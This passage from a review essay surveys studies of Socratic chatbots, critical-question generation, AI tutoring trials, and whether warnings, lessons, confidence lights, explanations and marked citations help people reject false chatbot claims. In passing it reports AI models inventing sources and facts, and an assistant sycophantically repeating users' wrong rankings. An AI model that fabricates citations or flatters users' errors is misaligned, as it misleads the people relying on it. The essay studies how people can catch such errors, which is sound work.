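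Vasileiou and colleagues accept that it is still an open question how easily people can find and correct mistakes in such a system, and whether inspecting the arguments takes longer than doing the work unaided. An experiment could settle much of this by planting the same invented sources and false warrants in graphs and in ordinary answers with citations, then comparing how many faults people find in each and how long they take. It should also count the correct entries people wrongly reject, since a graph that made users suspicious of everything would lead them to find many of the planted faults.

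A finished graph has another drawback for students. The data analyst in Vink and colleagues' study said that working through documents was also a way of learning to understand them, and worried about handing that work to a system. A student who receives the Ugandan argument with its warrant already filled in can look up the virus, but gets no practice in noticing that the argument needed a warrant. A chatbot that asked the student to supply the warrant might give them that practice.

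## Would a chatbot that questions its user protect critical thinking?

A chatbot that asks students for a missing warrant leaves part of the reasoning to them. *Toward Reasonable Parrots* (Musi, Kokciyan and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should build models that routinely do this. It says models should argue with users by asking for reasons, expressing doubts and suggesting alternatives, so that people think critically instead of leaving the thinking to the model.

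The title plays on "stochastic parrots", a well-known description of language models as programs that string together likely words without understanding them. Musi and colleagues accept that models will remain parrots of a kind, but want them to follow three principles. Relevance means a model's arguments fit the task and context. Responsibility means it consistently gives evidence for its claims. Freedom means it keeps a discussion open.

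### A child who wants a new smartphone

In April 2025, Musi and colleagues wrote to ChatGPT as a child who wanted to convince their parents that they needed a new smartphone. ChatGPT listed tactics, such as showing responsibility and finding the right moment, and offered to draft a speech. When the researchers asked instead whether a child should buy a new iPhone, it replied that this depended on the child's age, maturity and needs, and on the family's values and finances. ChatGPT could produce these considerations, but it left most of them out when asked for help with persuasion.

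Musi and colleagues compare the first reply with an ideal critical discussion. The argumentation theorists Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst developed this four-stage account of how people can resolve a disagreement by reasoning.

| Stage | What the participants do | What ChatGPT left out |
|---|---|---|
| Confrontation | Find out whether they disagree | It didn't question the child's position, for example by asking the child's age. |
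| Opening | Establish what they both accept | It didn't ask why the child wanted the phone. |
| Argumentation | Give arguments and test them against objections | It argued for one side only. |
| Conclusion | Decide whether the original position holds | It treated the position as fixed from the start. |

To fill these gaps, they wrote a prompt that tells a model to play four parrots. The Socratic parrot challenges the user's starting points, the Cynical parrot rebuts arguments, the Eclectic parrot offers alternatives, and the Aristotelian parrot points out fallacies. In the version with Claude 3.7, the Socratic parrot asked what was wrong with the child's current phone, and the Cynical parrot asked whether the child just wanted the latest gadget. The child answered that all their friends had new phones and that their own was a bit old. The Eclectic parrot then asked whether the old phone had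 become worse at everyday tasks, and the Aristotelian parrot identified an appeal to popularity.

This position paper offers sample dialogues with three models but no test on learners. The dialogues also fall short of the paper's own standards. None of the parrots asks the child's age, which Musi and colleagues say a reasonable arguer would at least have done. The prompt also doesn't tell the parrots to give evidence for their own claims, so the samples reveal little about the principle of responsibility, which matters most for unsubstantiated claims.

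### Critical questions about an expert's opinion

An instruction to "challenge the user" doesn't specify which questions a chatbot should ask. The philosopher Douglas Walton offered more guidance by sorting everyday arguments into types, called argumentation schemes, each with its own critical questions. One scheme is the argument from expert opinion, which concludes that a claim is probably true because an expert in the relevant field says so. Walton lists six questions for testing this kind of argument.

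Suppose a chatbot tells a student that a respected historian of Portugal dated the Treaty of Tordesillas to 1494 in a journal article. The historian is real and the date is right, but the article doesn't exist.

| Critical question | What the student would find |
|---|---|
| Is she a credible expert? | Yes |
| Is she an expert in this field? | Yes |
| What exactly did she say? | The student can't find the article. |
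| Is she personally trustworthy? | Nothing suggests otherwise. |
| Do other experts agree? | Yes, they also give 1494. |
| What evidence is her statement based on? | There is no article in which to look. |

Four of the six questions get reassuring answers. Only the questions about her exact words and her evidence reveal that the source is missing. The problem is realistic, because the audit of scientific papers found that when invented references named real researchers, those researchers tended to be well published.

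The question about other experts is more useful when the claim itself is wrong. If the chatbot had quoted a real virologist as saying that the Ebola vaccine protects for at least ten years, the student could discover that the prescribing information lists the duration of protection as unknown. That would be a good reason to doubt the claim, but it wouldn't show that the quotation was invented.

If the chatbot names no source, the student is treating the chatbot as the expert. The student should still ask what the evidence is, but look for the answer outside the chatbot.

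### Can models write good critical questions?

*Critical Questions Generation* (2024) proposed that models should write critical questions automatically, and found that many of the questions they wrote weren't critical. *Overview of the Critical Questions Generation Shared Task* (Calvo Figueras, Bengoetxea and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition in which 13 teams built systems to write them. Each system received passages from real debates and wrote three questions about each passage.

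A question counted as useful if its answer could challenge an argument in the passage. In one passage, a speaker said that a form of capitalism wasn't producing "sufficient surpluses". It was useful to ask how to define and measure a sufficient surplus, but a question about whether the argument supported socialist policies was invalid because the answer wouldn't test anything the speaker had said.

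Journalists who specialize in detecting misinformation had already labeled a set of reference questions as useful, unhelpful or invalid. A program gave each new question the label of the most similar reference question. If none was similar enough, the organizers judged the question themselves.

The winning system scored 67.6%, so 69 of its 102 questions were useful. The better of two simple baselines scored 52.9%. *ELLIS Alicante at CQs-Gen 2025* (Favero, Frases and colleagues, 2025) describes the winning method, in which GPT-4o wrote eight questions and then selected the best three in a separate step. In the team's tests with smaller models, selection was the weak point. The selected questions were useful 59% of the time, compared with 56% for a random choice. A perfect choice from the same eight would have reached about 94%.

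Some questions contained invented facts. In one short passage, Hillary Clinton discussed an agreement without naming it, and many systems made up which agreement she meant. The models are now old, and newer ones may well do better, but the score only measures whether a question could challenge an argument, not whether a student would learn from it.

### What trials of questioning chatbots found

Some of the best evidence that questions help comes from mathematics. In *Turning Errors into Successes*, Asher, Cao and Carvalho (2026) had 400 adults practice writing equations for fencing problems, such as enclosing a yard with a gate. They randomly assigned people to see only the correct answer after each attempt, read a general explanation, read both a general explanation and one of their own mistake, or work with a Socratic tutor that guided them with questions.

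On test questions similar to the practice problems, the Socratic group scored 0.24 standard deviations higher than the people who read explanations. That gain would move an average learner from the 50th percentile to about the 59th. Asher and colleagues had predicted no benefit, which makes the result more convincing. But the Socratic group did no better on questions that went beyond the practiced material. It also spent nearly twice as long on the session, so the extra practice may have mattered more than the questioning.

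*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, 2025) reports a trial with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 in five British schools. Pupils who got a mathematics question wrong received either a written hint or a chat with a tutor. A human tutor wrote the messages in some chats. In the others, Google's LearnLM model drafted Socratic messages, and a human tutor checked them and changed about a quarter. Pupils then got the first question on the next topic right 66.2% of the time after LearnLM's help, 60.7% after a human tutor's and 56.2% after a hint. The difference between LearnLM and the human tutors could be due to chance.

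Results for argument are mixed. In *Thinking Is Not Writing*, Favero, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues (2026) tested MAIKE, a Socratic chatbot that writes and selects questions much as the competition's winning system does. They randomly assigned 65 secondary students in Switzerland to revise an essay with either MAIKE or a simpler chatbot. After excluding three students who barely attempted the task, they found that 12 of 30 MAIKE users (40%) and 13 of 32 users of the simpler chatbot (41%) improved their essays.

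MAIKE users devoted more of their messages to ideas (56% against 44%), but the evidence for a difference was weak after a correction for multiple tests. Both chatbots refused to give answers or write text, so the study doesn't compare a chatbot that questions with one that answers. Favero and colleagues also cite a study by Namaziandost and Teng that comes closer to that comparison, and which reported larger gains in critical thinking and argumentation with a Socratic agent than with a generic chatbot or no AI.

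Socratic questions did not significantly improve people's accuracy in a study of fact-checking, though people still became more confident with them. In *It Matters How You Say It*, Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026) asked 98 people to judge 40 claims as true or false. Participants could request advice, which came in eight styles, and then change their answers. Step-by-step explanations raised accuracy by about 22 percentage points. Socratic questions took people 18 seconds longer per claim than a plain statement of the evidence.

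The advice in that study consisted of single handwritten messages, so a chatbot that followed up on people's answers might do better. Each style also covered only five claims, and no claim appeared in more than one style, so some of the differences may come from the claims themselves.

An earlier experiment by Danry and colleagues, which Favero and colleagues cite, had the opposite result. People identified logically flawed statements more accurately when AI feedback took the form of questions than when it explained the flaw. Questions may help mainly when people already have what they need to answer them, which would explain both results. A reader can find a gap in an argument by thinking about it, but can't work out a missing fact that way.

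Chatbots that argue a case do supply facts. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), 68 people judged claims about COVID-19 more accurately after a debate between two AIs than after advice from one. This gives some support to the idea of using several chatbots that disagree. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), a chatbot argued for the right answer about whether news items were real. This reduced people's belief in false items but didn't make them better at judging news without the chatbot.

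How a chatbot argues may matter too. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) describes an earlier study in which persuasive chatbots encouraged self-reflection, while combative ones led people to reinforce their own counterarguments. A Cynical parrot could easily have the same effect as the combative chatbots.

### Do people want to be questioned?

Many people turn to a chatbot because they want an answer. Participants in the fact-checking study particularly disliked advice that asked them questions. In the British trial, the most common reason tutors edited LearnLM's messages was to adjust the pace so that pupils didn't become exasperated (44.3% of edits). One tutor described pupils who had the right answer and wanted to leave while the model kept asking how they got it.

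Students can also avoid questioning when it is optional. Asher and colleagues describe Oreopoulos and Low's two-year randomized trial of Khanmigo, Khan Academy's tutoring chatbot, in 18 middle schools. The typical student used Khanmigo in only 17% of the sessions in which they made mistakes, and 14.5% of students' messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Test scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year, about the same as with Khan Academy practice without generative AI.

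Some people don't mind being questioned. The Socratic group in the fencing experiment found its session more interesting and less frustrating than the other groups did, even though it took longer. But the tutor stepped in only after participants had made an attempt, and they had signed up for a paid study, so a student with homework due in an hour may be less patient.

Musi and colleagues anticipate some of this in their prompt, which tells the model not to overwhelm the user with many parrots at once and lets the user end the conversation at any time. This answers the complaint about annoyance well, but it weakens the protection, because the students who most need to be questioned can leave after one message and ask another chatbot for the answer.

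### Questions that contain errors, and users who can't answer

A model that asks questions can still mislead. "Which of Galileo's lessons influenced Aristotle most?" falsely implies that Galileo influenced Aristotle, and a student busy looking for an answer may not notice. Musi and colleagues reply that the parrots don't need flawless reasoning or up-to-date facts, because their purpose is to improve the user's reasoning. This is reasonable in the smartphone example, since the child knows more about the phone than the model does. It is much less convincing for history or medicine, where the student may be unable to recognize a bad question.

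The tutoring trials don't settle this, because their tutors were given answers that a chatbot taking questions on any subject doesn't have. Reviewers found only five factual errors in the 3,617 messages that LearnLM drafted, but the model was given explanations of the pupil's misconception. The tutor in the fencing experiment was given the correct equation.

Ordinary models may also challenge people too little. When Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o simulate lessons about faulty arguments in *Tackling the Root of Misinformation by Teaching Laypeople about Logical Fallacies*, 53% of the dialogues contained no explicit challenge to the student. They built a tutor that looks for gaps in the student's evidence and assumptions, and 20 people rated it above ordinary models. They also scored tutors higher for holding their position. That makes sense when the text is known to contain a fallacy,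 but outside such lessons, the model may be defending its own mistake.

Novices may also not know enough to answer the chatbot's questions, a problem Musi and colleagues don't address directly. In the fact-checking study, one claim was that Phil Knight created the sportswear company ASICS. The Socratic advice was a question about how Nike and ASICS were connected, which helps only someone who knows that Knight co-founded Nike. Sabouri and colleagues report that people who couldn't answer the questions kept their original opinions.

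Smaller questions can help, but even in the fencing experiment, people failed to resolve 36% of their errors through the dialogue. A tutor therefore also needs to provide information when its questions stop working. If a student can't say where the historian gave the date of the treaty, the tutor could send them to the journal's index, where the article isn't listed.

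## Do warnings, shown reasons and training help people reject false claims?

An AI tutor will send a student to the journal's index only if it detects that the article may not exist, but many other measures against false claims don't depend on such detection. A developer can put the same warning under every answer, and a school can teach students how chatbots go wrong. These measures may lead people to accept fewer false claims, but may also lead them to reject true ones, so a fair test has to count both.

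Suppose a model gives 100 answers, 10 of them wrong, and a warning makes a user reject 17 answers they would otherwise have accepted. If the user can't tell which answers are wrong, they will reject about 15 right ones and 2 wrong ones. Now suppose a checker flags individual answers instead, catching 80% of the wrong ones and mistakenly flagging 10% of the right ones. A user who rejects every flagged answer also rejects 17, but 8 of those are wrong.

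The value of a measure also depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Let *e* be the share of claims that are wrong, *f* the fall in the share of wrong claims people accept, and *t* the fall in the share of correct claims they accept. If accepting a wrong claim does *k* times as much harm as rejecting a correct one, the measure helps when

*k* > (1 − *e*) · *t* / (*e* · *f*)

If 10% of claims are false, a warning that lowers acceptance of true and false claims equally helps only if *k* is above 9. The checker helps even if *k* is only slightly above 1.

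A general warning would do better than this if it made users look more closely and they knew enough to recognize the errors, but beginners know little. A selective signal, which marks some claims as more doubtful than others, can make up for this lack of knowledge if the system behind it can distinguish true claims from false ones.

### Warnings on every answer

Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested the familiar warning "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." on 186 medical students. For each of three written cases, the students chose between two diagnoses, then read advice, presented as ChatGPT's, that argued for the one they had not chosen. They switched diagnoses 15.9% of the time with the warning and 15.3% without it.

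The warning had no detectable effect, but the trial is weak evidence about false claims. Kıyak and colleagues designed each case to fit both diagnoses, so the advice wasn't clearly right or wrong. The students also ignored most of the advice, so a warning could not have made them much more cautious.

A chatbot can also include the warning in its answers. Li and colleagues, who ran the experiment with the faulty statistics chatbot, later tested one that expressed uncertainty in every answer. Learners adopted fewer of its wrong answers, but the effects on learning were mixed. The wording didn't help learners tell good answers from bad ones, and some used the chatbot less, so they probably missed correct help too. Li and colleagues conclude that such signals need to be more credible.

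The researchers also tested shorter answers, which helped learners detect errors involving a logical fallacy but didn't lead them to consult other sources more often. Suppose a chatbot argues that ice cream causes drowning because sales and drownings rise together. A learner can find the fault in that argument, and will find it more easily in two sentences than in ten. But a wrong definition of the median has no faulty reasoning to find, even in a short answer.

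Distrusting AI in general may not protect people from its specific false claims. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a study in which a lesson warning people about AI as a source lowered their trust in it but did not reduce the influence of its false claims on their reasoning.

People's existing habits may partly explain why general warnings have little effect. In *The Decision to Verify*, 199 people answered factual questions with a chatbot that was wrong half the time, and they could check its answers elsewhere. Whether they checked depended mainly on existing attitudes, such as trust in chatbots, and not on the answer. Some always checked and others never did. A warning may do little for either group, because the first already checks and the second may ignore it.

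Still, general warnings sometimes work. *PaperTrail* (2026) cites research in which simple disclaimers that stayed on the screen were effective. Marking uncertain words or withholding direct answers also reduced over-reliance, but these methods often took users more time and didn't reliably help them rely on the right answers.

### A four-minute lesson

Teaching people how a model works might help more than a one-line warning. *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) tested this with 36 Estonian students in their last year of high school. All read a brief introduction to ChatGPT. A randomly chosen 19 also read about how it works, where it fails and how to use it well, and spent an average of 4.3 minutes on the whole text.

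The students then decided whether to use GPT-4o's solutions to eight mathematics puzzles. Four of the eight solutions were wrong, and overall, students accepted 52.1% of the wrong ones.

| | Introduction only | Introduction and lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong solutions accepted | 55.9% | 48.7% |
| Correct solutions accepted | 80.9% | 63.2% |
| Gap between the two | 25.0 points | 14.5 points |

The fall in correct solutions accepted was statistically significant, but the fall in wrong ones could easily be due to chance. The lesson seems to have made students more skeptical without making them better at spotting errors. If it had the same effects on users of a model that was wrong 10% of the time, it would be worthwhile only if accepting a wrong answer did more than 22 times as much harm as rejecting a right one, though the study was too small to make this figure precise.

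Students who rejected a wrong solution often didn't find the right one. They chose the correct answer in only 22 of 69 such cases, not much better than guessing among the four remaining options.

Taking longer didn't clearly help. Students who spent more time on the wrong solutions tended to accept fewer of them, but the same was true of the correct solutions. These are only correlations, and a student who finds a puzzle hard may be both slower and more doubtful.

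Puppart and Aru cite two earlier experiments in which short texts worked better. Chiang and Yin's text warned people that an AI system performed worse on unfamiliar data, which told them when to be careful, unlike a general warning that AI makes mistakes. Morrill and Noetel's five-minute text reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance. Puppart and Aru suggest that people may trust language models differently from the simulated AI systems in earlier experiments.

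### Longer training, with practice

Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, studied 116 French students aged 13 to 15. Of these, 76 had attended a two-hour workshop on how models fail, where they practiced judging and improving requests and answers. Two days later, all 116 students solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested request to the chatbot, and half of these requests left out important information.

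Students who had attended the workshop accepted 51.5% of the incomplete requests, compared with 66.7% for the other students. They accepted 74.4% of the complete requests, compared with 79.2%, a difference that could be due to chance. The workshop students were also better at judging whether the chatbot's answers were correct. After accepting an incomplete request, they asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% for the other students.

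This looks like the selective doubt that the short lesson failed to produce, but the evidence for it is weak. Clerc and colleagues also measured sensitivity, a term from signal detection theory for how well people tell two things apart, separate from any general tendency to say yes or no. Sensitivity was higher in the workshop group, but not significantly. Class timetables determined who attended, so the groups may have differed from the start. Also, an incomplete request isn't a false claim, and the workshop didn't teach students to check facts against outside sources.

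Training can also improve what the model writes. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) had 60 people rank items by their importance for survival, first alone and then with an AI assistant. The participants did this before and after a lesson on how to write requests to the assistant, and for some of them the lesson focused on sycophancy. After the lesson, the assistant repeated fewer of people's wrong rankings, so its advice improved, but errors still spread through the conversations. Everyone received some training, so practice with the task may explain part of the improvement.

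In the 2025 trial summarized in NEJM Clinician, planted errors misled physicians who had all taken a 20-hour course. The trial therefore can't show whether they would have done worse without it.

### A traffic light for each case

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a later study by the same team, tested a selective signal. Seventy-two physicians with AI training diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice contained planted errors in three of the cases. One randomly chosen group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and a rating of the advice on each case, shown as a number and a red, orange or green light.

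According to the trial's registered plan, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 each give a confidence rating for the advice. The light is red if their average rating is below ChatGPT's accuracy on the medical tests, orange if it is higher but below 100%, and green only at 100%. For example, if ChatGPT's accuracy is 85%, an average rating of 80% gives a red light and an average of 93% gives an orange one.

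The group with the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the whole gain came from the three cases with planted errors, it would be about 15 points on those cases. But the score combines all six cases, so it doesn't show how much the cues reduced acceptance of wrong advice, or whether they changed acceptance of correct advice. It also doesn't separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the accuracy figure, which is a general warning.

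Planted errors may also be unusually easy for the rating models to detect. The researchers inserted these errors, so GPT-5.1 was not especially likely to make the same ones. A checker can share the mistakes that a related model makes on its own, so the traffic light could work less well in a hospital than in the trial.

### Reasons can increase trust in wrong answers

People might be able to spot doubtful claims themselves if they could see the model's reasons. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, 101 US radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases from short descriptions and scans. One group worked without a model, and the others saw GPT-4's advice in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of the five most likely diagnoses with a brief justification for each, or step-by-step reasoning that led to one diagnosis.

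| Format | GPT-4's accuracy | Wrong diagnoses followed | Correct diagnoses followed | Gain over no model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | 25–31% | 81–90% | 5.0 points (could be chance) |
| List of five | 65% | 63–80% | 75–88% | 2.5 points (could be chance) |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 30% | 91–94% | 12.2 points |

For the list, the accuracy and the shares followed refer to the first diagnosis. The ranges cover advice with correct and incorrect explanations.

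Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning did best, and the researchers conclude that it helps physicians identify errors. The table supports that conclusion only in comparison with the list. Radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw almost no explanation. The main differences between these two groups were that those who saw the reasoning followed correct diagnoses somewhat more often and that GPT-4 gave them more correct diagnoses.

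When the analysis included only cases in which GPT-4 was consistently right or consistently wrong across formats, the reasoning had no significant advantage. Its advantage remained significant in another analysis that adjusted for whether the advice was correct.

The list may have increased trust in wrong answers. The researchers suggest that a list of five options looks complete, so physicians stop considering others. That is plausible, but GPT-4 was wrong on seven cases with the list, five with the diagnosis alone and four with the reasoning. Some of the errors in the list may also have been easier to believe, and radiologists might have reached some of the same wrong diagnoses without help.

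*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that, for general questions, explanations led people to accept more answers, including wrong ones. Clickable sources led people to accept more correct answers and fewer wrong ones. Inconsistencies within an explanation could also make people less likely to accept a wrong answer.

### Citations that mark the error

Law, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots*, tested explanations that included a warning only when a claim was wrong. They showed 90 people ten statements about visitors to an online shop, four of which were wrong. One group saw only the statements, and another also saw the computer code behind them. A third group saw "citations", panels that showed the steps of the calculation in plain form. When a statement was wrong, the panel marked both the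 claim and the conflicting figure in red.

People rated each statement's accuracy from −3 to 3:

| | No explanation | Code | Citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong statements | 1.63 | 0.03 | −2.17 |
| Correct statements | 1.11 | 2.40 | 2.79 |

Without an explanation, people rated the wrong statements slightly higher than the correct ones. Citations lowered the ratings of wrong statements and raised those of correct ones. The advantage of citations over code was statistically significant only for the wrong statements. In an earlier experiment with another 90 people, where all the statements were correct, citations and code raised ratings by a similar amount.

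The red marking probably explains much of the effect on wrong statements. For example, one statement gave the share of visitors aged 45 to 70 who came from email, but the calculation had covered all ages. A reader shown only the steps could easily miss that. Every wrong statement in the citation group was marked, and no correct one was, so the experiment can't show how well citations work without marking or when correct statements are marked by mistake. It also measured what people believed about the statements, not what they did with them.

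### When the model asks a question first

A model may ask users clarifying questions about what they want before it answers. Unlike Socratic questions, these don't challenge the user's reasoning. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people used an assistant for everyday decisions such as choosing an apartment or planning a trip. The assistant asked half of them two questions about their preferences before answering. Each person saw three answers, two of which broke a stated requirement.

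In one scenario, the user needed a smart lock installed within a week. The assistant asked whether they wanted to install it themselves. Its faulty answer matched their choice but gave a two-week delivery time.

People who answered the questions accepted 52% of the faulty answers unchanged, compared with 39% for those who weren't asked any. They also accepted more of the correct answers, 76% against 61%, and spent less time reviewing the answers, 55 seconds on average instead of 81. The gap between the acceptance rates for correct and faulty answers hardly changed, at 24 points against 22, so the questions seem to have reassured people about the answers in general, whether correct or faulty.

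People who had answered questions were less likely to report the error when it was next to a point the assistant had asked about (23%) than when it was elsewhere (37%). They also accepted 60% of the answers with an adjacent error, compared with 43% of the others. People may have assumed that the assistant had handled the delivery correctly because it had asked about installation. A question can therefore draw attention away from a nearby error.

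Zheng and colleagues tested broken requirements instead of false facts because false facts were even harder to detect. In a pilot study with 21 people, six found a broken requirement but only one found a factual error, although the sources were available. The main results may therefore understate how many false facts people would miss.

### Do selective signals do better than general warnings?

| Measure | Selective? | Wrong claims accepted | Correct claims accepted |
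|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty in every answer | No | Fewer | Probably fewer |
| Four-minute lesson | No | No clear change | Fewer |
| Clarifying questions | No | More | More |
| Step-by-step reasoning, compared with a bare diagnosis | No | No clear change | Somewhat more |
| Traffic light and accuracy figure | Partly | Probably fewer | Unknown |
| Citations with errors marked | Yes | Rated less accurate | Rated more accurate |

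The results mostly fit the idea. The only measure in the table that clearly improved people's responses to both kinds of claim also identified which claims were wrong. But the tasks and users differed, and none of these experiments compared a general warning with a selective one on the same task. General measures can also work, as some simple disclaimers and Morrill and Noetel's text did.

After the smart-lock experiment, the researchers explained each error and asked people whether they had noticed it. People who said they had noticed the specific error had accepted the faulty paragraph 24% of the time, compared with 90% for those who had only suspected that something was wrong and 92% for those who had noticed nothing. A vague suspicion, which is roughly what a general warning can produce, seems to have made very little difference. These answers relied on memory, though, and people who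 had rejected a paragraph may have been more inclined to say they had seen the error.

A selective signal can also do harm when it is wrong. PsyPost's *ChatGPT fact checks can reduce trust in accurate headlines, study finds* describes an experiment with 2,159 people in which a model's fact checks could reduce their trust in accurate headlines. For a physician, a signal that wrongly marks a diagnosis as correct may be worse, because it gives them a reason to stop checking.
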